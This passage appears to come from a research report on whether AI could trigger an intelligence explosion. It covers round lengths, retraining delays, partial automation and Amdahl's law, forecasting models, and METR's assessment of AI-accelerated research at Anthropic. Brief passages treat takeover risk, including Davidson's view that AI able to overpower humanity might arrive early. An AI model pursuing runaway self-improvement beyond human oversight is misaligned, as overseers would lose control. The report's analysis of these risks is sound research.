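Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later round takes 25% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first nine rounds take about 44 months and raise capability 512-fold. Eleven more rounds, at one month each, raise it to about a million times its starting level, if it doesn't reach a ceiling first. The growth rate stops rising once rounds reach the one-month minimum, but 11 of the 20 doublings happen after that point.

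This sequence depends on the gain per round. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible, though nobody has measured the gain per round well enough to know whether it is right.

### How long real rounds take

In Ord's examples, a round of improvement takes anywhere from seconds to decades. The quickest is changing an AI agent's scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools. One of the slowest is designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips.

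Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops. The estimates in the last two columns are very rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Loop | What AI does | Length of a round | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
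| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a leading model, less for changes after training | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better machines for making them | Many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs factories, using robots | Years | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

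Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in this order, partly because software research is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect their own data on how their staff do it. An explosion could therefore run on software alone (about a 50% chance of acceleration, by Forethought's estimate), on software and chip technology together (75%), or on all three loops (90%). A software-only explosion could happen most suddenly, but it is the least likely to keep accelerating.

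Scaffolds are the quickest part of the software loop to change, but changing them leaves the model itself unchanged. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold to make some improvements and then run out, much as a compiler that compiles itself stops improving. Post-training, the further training after a model learns to predict text, takes days to months. Forethought cites an estimate that some techniques applied after the main training improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. It suggests that if AI could find and test such techniques within a day, effective compute might double daily for a while, about a hundred times the recent pace. Once the techniques ran out, the time needed to train new models would limit the pace.

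That main training, or pretraining, has grown about 1.4-fold longer a year since 2020 for leading language models, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms and still overtake. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for a run with a fixed end date is 1/*g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, *g* is about 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent best guess, the best length is under five months. If AI sped up progress so that algorithms improved threefold every tenth of a year, it would be about one month. Faster progress would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their training runs, although a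 shorter run on the same chips performs fewer calculations.

Rounds in the chip technology loop vary a lot in length. A factory can often start making a new chip design right away, but an improved lithography machine has to be built and installed before it makes any chips.

These figures are generation times, which, unlike doubling times, show how often one improvement can build on another. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, much less time than it takes to build a chip factory. This is possible because manufacturers build many factories at once and can switch existing ones to AI chips. Rounds of different lengths can also have the same doubling time, as when a one-second round doubles capability and a two-second round quadruples it.

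Outsiders know little about how long companies' rounds are. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found from release dates that two AI companies were releasing models at an increasing rate and three were not. Release dates are a poor measure of round length, since companies work on several models at once and keep some private. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the post-training that rewards models for answers a computer can check.

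### Retraining from scratch

If training a model takes three months, each round of improvement that requires retraining takes at least that long. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this delay would slow a software explosion without preventing it. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or, if enough of the calculations can run in parallel, an equally capable one in half the time.

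Forethought's central guess is that without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to halve the length of its training runs, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The effect is larger when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, two would be needed with it.

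That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also built a simple simulation in which AI takes over research when a training run still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The simulated company uses half of its compute for research and half for continually retraining its model. The table shows how many months it takes for capability to become infinite in the simulation.

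| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day run at the start | Retraining, 100-day run at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In these runs, retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long. This slowdown is modest, and it matters most when AI takes over research suddenly, because companies have had no reason to shorten their training runs beforehand.

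The infinities in the table also conflict with any minimum generation time. The simulation retrains the AI continually, so the AI benefits from each new algorithm a little at a time and no round has a minimum length. This makes the simulation least realistic near the end and a better guide in its early months. The simulation with retraining leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run the same model. A company could avoid some of the delay by relying on these.

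### Which kinds of sharp transition remain possible

A minimum generation time rules out infinite capability, but none of the four readings of "no intermediate stages" requires infinity.

Long rounds, if anything, make a jump between successive systems more likely. Research continues while a model trains, and Ord's theorem puts no limit on the gain from one round. If progress were ten times as fast as now and a new model still took three months, each model would be two and a half years of present-day progress ahead of the last. If a new model took one week, each would be about ten weeks of present-day progress ahead.

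The stages could still be too brief to use, although the minimum time for a round limits how brief they can be. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff in hours would need a loop of improvement that works without retraining, such as changes to scaffolds, and that loop would have to get from human to far superhuman ability before its gains ran out. With three-month rounds, people would have at least a few months between a model and the successor it helped to build, but several teams with staggered training runs could bring out new models more often.

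Burtsev reached a similar limit with a different model, in which improvements take a fixed time to feed back into research. Adding researchers and compute speeds up progress, but each pass through this feedback loop can multiply a small gain by at most a certain factor. If the factor is 2 and each pass takes six months, the gain can at most double every six months, however large the research effort.

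Even so, in the fastest of Burtsev's scenarios, which has a six-month loop, AI goes from broadly competent to superintelligent in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years in his model without feedback. The transition takes less time than one loop because a great deal of progress can happen within a single loop. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the two capability levels for illustration, so the 0.45 years is not a forecast, but it shows that a fixed delay doesn't guarantee a long intermediate stage.

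Whether AI has large effects on the world beforehand depends mostly on how quickly businesses and governments adopt it. Longer rounds give them more time with each model, but a few extra months matter little if adoption takes years.

Progress could continue without resting at any level even if each round took some minimum time, because exponential growth at a machine pace never pauses. The differences between the loops are a bigger problem for the idea that progress would not rest. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and rapid progress resumes only after AI has transformed chip technology or production. In another, progress accelerates only if all three loops work together, and it starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024. In both, significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion, which could give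 people years at an intermediate level. The third scenario has no such delay, because a millionfold software explosion within months also shortens the rounds in the other two loops.

Ord warns against taking much comfort from the difficulty of singular growth. If AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and he thinks that would already create many of the dangers. Every stage would still occur in the usual order, but one that would have taken five years would take six months.

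## Research that is only partly automated

For AI to make research ten times as fast, it has to take over at least 90% of the work, if people do the rest at the same pace as before. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do a fraction *f* of the work instantly. The rest still takes 100 × (1 − *f*) days, so research speeds up by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

This limit is 2 when *f* is 50%, 10 when it is 90%, and 100 when it is 99%. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be split among several processors.

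The period in which AI does some of the research and people do the rest is the most obvious candidate for an intermediate stage, and AI companies had entered it by 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI had done that 26% instantly and nothing else had changed, research would have been at most 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the true speed-up could be larger (see "What measurements inside AI companies show").

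### A gradual rise with an abrupt end

Suppose *f* rises steadily from 50% to 100% over two years.

| Months since the start | Share of the work AI does | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times |
| 12 | 75% | 4 times |
| 18 | 88% | 8 times |
| 21 | 94% | 16 times |
| 23 | 98% | 48 times |
| 24 | 100% | No limit |

AI takes over about 2% of the work every month. In the first month, this raises the maximum speed-up from 2 to 2.1. The maximum reaches 20 only in the third-to-last month, and in the following month it doubles from 24 to 48. Somebody who tracked only the share of work that AI did would see a straight line, with no sign of this acceleration.

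The speed-up follows a hyperbola even though the example contains no feedback loop. At the maximum speed, the first year yields 2.8 years' worth of research at the old pace, as do the next six months and the three months after that.

This abrupt end happens only if AI does its share of the work instantly. If AI instead does each automated task ten times as fast as a person, research is 3.1 times as fast after one year, 6.4 times after 21 months and 10 times at the end.

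The last tasks also have to be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If the share of work that AI does follows a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of exactly 100%, then

$$\frac{1}{1-f} = 1 + e^{at}$$

where *t* is the time since AI did half of the work and *a* is a constant. The part of the speed-up above 1 then grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Whether gradual automation ends abruptly therefore depends on the last few per cent of the work, about which there is the least evidence.

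### Moving staff and waiting for experiments

The bound assumes that people whose work AI takes over move to the work that remains. Suppose a company has 50 programmers and 50 people who plan experiments, and AI takes over all the programming. If the programmers leave, the planners plan as many experiments a year as before, so research is no faster. If the programmers become equally good planners, research can be twice as fast. At 99% automation, a hundredfold speed-up would require the entire staff to work on the last 1%, which only a few of them might do well. They would also duplicate one another's work. With *λ* at 0.6, as in the earlier examples, a hundred times as many people would get only about 16 times as much done.

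Limited compute can prevent the abrupt end altogether. If a fifth of research time is spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, research never becomes more than five times as fast. In the two-year example, research would reach that limit after 14 months and stay there. Researchers disagree about how firm such a limit would be, as "Whether each improvement makes the next one come faster" explains.

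But the speed-up can also exceed 1/(1 − *f*) if researchers change how they work. When code takes almost no effort to write, a team can run many more experiments and choose each one less carefully, so plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human judgement. The size of this effect was one of the inputs to the best-known model of partial automation.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He ranked AI systems by the effective compute used to train them, and asked how much more compute AI would need to get from 20% to 100%.

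Davidson had little evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a training run roughly 100,000 times as large. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of only 10 to 100. Davidson settled on 10,000 but considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

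In a rough calculation with no help from AI, growing investment crosses the gap in about eight years. Davidson's simulations suggested that AI's help would make the crossing about 2.5 times as fast, and a simple model in the report gives the same figure. It assumes that research always runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as it would without AI. If people alone would need a year for every ten percentage points of automation, the result is:

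| Share of tasks AI can do | Time without AI's help | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 3 years | 23 months |
| 50% to 80% | 3 years | 13 months |
| 80% to 90% | 1 year | 8 weeks |
| 90% to 100% | 1 year | 18 days |

The whole transition takes 3.2 years instead of eight, and most of that time passes before AI can do half of the work. The end is more abrupt than in the two-year example because faster research now also speeds up automation.

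In Davidson's full model, 1/(1 − *f*) is the least that automation achieves, because it counts only the gain from moving people to the remaining tasks. Abundant AI work adds more. With Davidson's best guess for how far one kind of work can replace another, the maximum is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)^{3}}$$

so automating half of the tasks makes research between two and eight times as fast. The full model also includes limits from equipment and compute.

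With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the crossing took about five years. Across 10,000 runs with random inputs, the median was about three years, but a tenth of the runs took under ten months and another tenth took over twelve years. Astral Codex Ten found that the model's online version produced no explosion if the user assumed either that extra researchers working in parallel add very little or that the tasks AI cannot do hold up nearly everything else.

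Davidson also expected delays in adoption to shorten the time between AI's first very large economic effects and AI that could overpower humanity. He thought the dangerous AI might even come first. AI's abilities could therefore improve gradually and still reach that point before AI had large economic effects.

Davidson's median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043, which now looks too late. The report assumed that algorithms for such AI would double in efficiency only every two and a half years, far slower than recent estimates. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

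### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that it published in April 2025. Its newer model divides the automation of research into coding and "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model has five main milestones:

- *Automated Coder:* a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
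- *Superhuman AI Researcher:* AI can do all AI software research, with taste equal to that of the best human researcher.
- *Superintelligent AI Researcher:* AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI:* AI is at least as good as the top experts at virtually every cognitive task.
- *Artificial superintelligence:* AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task.

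Research can stay in the first of these partly automated states for a long time. Once AI does all the coding, better coding adds less and less because compute limits the experiments. Further acceleration then has to come mostly from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. The AI Futures Project tested whether taste alone could sustain the acceleration. In the median case it could not, and each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings got faster.

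With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

The group had earlier expected much more from partial automation. Its *AI 2027* model, with median inputs, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted December 2031. About two years of that five-year delay came from lower estimates of the speed-up before full automation. The old model did not account for research getting harder as it advances, and it overestimated the help from weaker AI systems, partly because of a programming error.

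The new dates were not very stable either. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one input, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has fewer inputs, but it does not separate coding from taste or cover what happens after full automation.

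Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project began to rely more on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2x, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. By the simple bound, a 2x speed-up requires AI to do at least half of the coding, and a 20x speed-up requires at least 95%. The two-year example covers the same range in almost the same time.

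Small errors in the starting speed-up make a large difference. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 times as roughly a lower bound on the present speed-up, and starting there would stretch the 21 months to about 44. In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI does follows a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%, because the forecasters find it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some of them. As a result, the speed-up eventually grows faster than an exponential. The same update also accounted for the time needed to train each new AI model, which made very fast transitions less likely.

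### Growth spurts

Progress can also stall if AI improves only some components of the technology. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes whose compute costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Here *A* is overall efficiency, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose each process uses half of the compute at the start, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling *A*₂ raises overall efficiency by 33%. The next doubling adds 20%, and the one after that 11%. Overall efficiency never more than doubles, however efficient the second process becomes. This is the same bound as before, with compute in place of time.

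At first, each gain could make AI better at finding the next one, so growth might accelerate for a while. The spurt then fades unless AI also learns to improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run more efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of model, which can require a large training run to test properly. A company could easily mistake a spurt for the start of an explosion. If AI learned to improve different components at different times, progress might come in bursts separated by pauses, and a pause near the human level would be an intermediate stage that people could use.

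### Acceleration in narrow skills only

AI could even get better at AI research at an accelerating rate without becoming much better at most other things. In another model from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise both a narrow capability, which helps find more algorithms, and a broad one, which determines economic output but doesn't feed back into research.

Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the broad capability by 10%, the next by 5%, the one after that by 2.5%, and so on. As in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even if efficiency eventually doubles every day. A shortage of data could make gains shrink like this, because AI can generate and check its own practice problems in programming but has fewer ways to do so for tasks like running a hospital.

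Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. They expect it to include software, games and much of mathematics, so AI could solve famous problems and help design new materials while messier fields changed slowly. AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 fits this description fairly well, but it doesn't show that AI research was accelerating in the same way.

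The division may not last. An AI working only to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either discovery could quickly raise broad capabilities too. In that case, the world might see modest effects for years and then very large ones, even though research had been accelerating all along.

### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that partial automation will lead to an explosion at all. In *State of play of AI progress*, an Interconnects post replying to *AI 2027*, he argues that AI research is too messy for AI to master the way AlphaGo mastered Go. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas researchers examine data, form hunches and make expensive bets on them. For example, while training an open model called Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of artificial examples of following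 instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that steady optimisation would not have reached.

Lambert also borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The passage Lambert quotes about Allen also cites a separate study, which found that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a crude measure of invention, but Bloom and colleagues' studies of research productivity support the general point.

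AI agents had become much more useful by March 2026, when Lambert wrote *Lossy self-improvement* for Interconnects. Lambert agrees that they are improving AI, but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers balance many goals at once. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can direct 30 or 40 well, and hardly anybody could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. Lambert expects AI companies to remain in this intermediate stage for a few years, and thinks AI might replace most remote workers during that time.

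The best reply is that each brake only slows research, and more research effort may overcome it. The complexity brake corresponds to *β* in the growth equation, and similar ideas from similar agents correspond to a low *λ*. An explosion is still possible if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh both. The tasks that require people can also change. In the two-year example, human work delays research in every month until the last, but the amount of it keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Davidson and other economists in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

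Events have also weakened part of Lambert's case. In 2025 Lambert cited the popular question of why AI had made no discoveries despite having learned so much of human knowledge. That question no longer applies to mathematics after the proofs of 2026. But computers can check mathematical results, so the proofs are consistent with Lambert's argument that AI does very well only where such checking is possible.

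Research taste is a better test. Lambert expects the intuition of the best few researchers and the time to run experiments to remain the final limits. AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though again on tasks whose answers could be checked.

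## What measurements inside AI companies show

Anthropic is the best-documented example of a company where AI has taken over part of the research. The fullest public account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after METR staff spent eleven weeks there. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. If they are right, an intermediate stage has begun, because AI was speeding up research well before it could do all of it.

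### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, however, that METR neither asked for nor got access to the models themselves.

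METR would not have been surprised if the true pace of progress had been 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the effects of each cause add up, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

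Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

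Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

### A line with a bend in it

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. These indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

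$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Statisticians estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, so two models can share a scale even if they never took the same test. A reference page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of these overlap with Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

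Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a given date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. In METR's main analysis, the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

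A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. If one model in the middle of the year were seven to ten months ahead of the trend, and later models kept that lead but progressed at the old pace, a line fitted to the year's scores would be about 1.9 times as steep as before. The size of jump needed depends on how the line is fitted. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, halfway through the year that METR examined, and its cybersecurity abilities were about seven months ahead of trend.

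The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single jump at Mythos with no other change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support that explanation, but that the internal models rule it out because they continue the steeper trend. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. If so, the acceleration is real but smaller than the headline figure.

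### Other causes of a faster pace

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

A more awkward alternative is that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Epoch AI had already linked an acceleration in 2024 to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, whose progress roughly doubled in speed at that time. Anthropic's pace did not change much until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents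 of 2024 were too weak.

If AI agents were the main cause, one might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up a second time, since its researchers also use agents heavily. But nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company, although the data are sparse and noisy. This objection only partly applies to METR's account, because METR says that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to the acceleration a year later. However, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that figure.

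When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The lower figure also fits nostalgebraist's suggestion, because OpenAI's faster progress from 2024 would raise the earlier pace that METR compares the latest year to.

The headline figure could also be affected by companies training models on problems that resemble their benchmarks, which can raise scores without improving the models' other work as much. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The best models already get nearly everything right, so fewer questions can tell them apart. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much as programming and mathematics, and METR calls the link between its figures and broader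 real-world ability uncertain.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to the summary of the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

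Anthropic's own statements moved towards that threshold during the year. In April, it said AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall speedup above 2 plausible.

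METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

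METR and Anthropic had disagreed before about the importance of partial automation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and accepted its conclusion that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but not the argument for it. Among other problems, METR said, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

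In early November Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said that it had done so. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement therefore does not confirm METR's estimate of the past year. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion depends partly on the baseline, because METR compared the past year with an average over nineteen months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during those nineteen months, its recent pace could be twice the average and still less than twice the fastest rate.

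### Why the figures range from 1.4 to 12

Other measurements give very different impressions of how much AI helps.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of how much faster they do their own work, October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic contributor per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times |
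| Technical workers' estimate of their speed, early 2026 | 3 times |
| Technical workers' estimate of the value of their work, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve, according to METR | about 2 times |

Most of the gap comes from measuring different things. A researcher who writes code eight times as fast still has to decide what to try, wait for the experiment to finish and interpret the result.

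In a METR note of July 2026, Thomas Kwa worked out what the eightfold increase in code implies for a researcher's total output. (Kwa gives the conclusions as a personal opinion, with which others at METR disagree.) Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does nothing for the other half. In a standard economic model, total output is the square root of the code produced multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times the code then gives

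$$\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$$

times the output. Kwa also varied how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, using the elasticity of substitution *σ* again:

| *σ* | Speed-up in coding needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

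The total barely changes, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will write eight times as much of it only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase, because researchers spend most of their day coding.

If the other work were a strict bottleneck, the same 1/(1 − *f*) bound would apply, and even instant coding could at most double a researcher's output. Nobody would then have a reason to merge more than twice as much code. The eightfold increase is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck, provided the extra code is worth having.

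The eightfold increase in code may not all be extra work done. AI can use more lines than a person for the same task, and in METR's 2025 trial developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4. After also allowing for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code, Kwa estimates an overall increase of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers also write things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

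Longer code probably can't explain the whole increase. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's note raises another problem, based on experience with product development. A team that can build more ideas may test many more of them and still find good ones about as often as before. One Anthropic researcher gave METR a similar but more optimistic account, saying that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Neither account includes how many of the additional experiments lead to improvements that the company keeps, which is the number needed to settle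 the matter.

### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys measure the benefit more directly, but they rely on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI, which they may misjudge. In METR's first controlled trial, experienced developers who used AI between February and June 2025 thought it had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new data as unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part, and tasks are hard to time when one person runs several agents at once. The best method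 for measuring the speed-up therefore became less usable as the speed-up seemed to grow.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of two days works much faster, but adds little value if the display hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

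Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judged this in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. The respondents were a convenience sample from many organisations. METR paid about 70% of them, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied, so their estimates may be higher or lower than those of researchers at leading AI companies.

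The twelvefold figure for Anthropic comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Some of the difference could be real, because Anthropic's staff had newer and stronger models than METR's respondents did, but the question was again about each person's own work.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra argues from the other direction, starting with a doubling of overall progress and asking how much faster researchers must have become. Overall progress here means growth in effective compute, which comes from both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each used to contribute half of the growth and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency has to grow three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra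 uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration.

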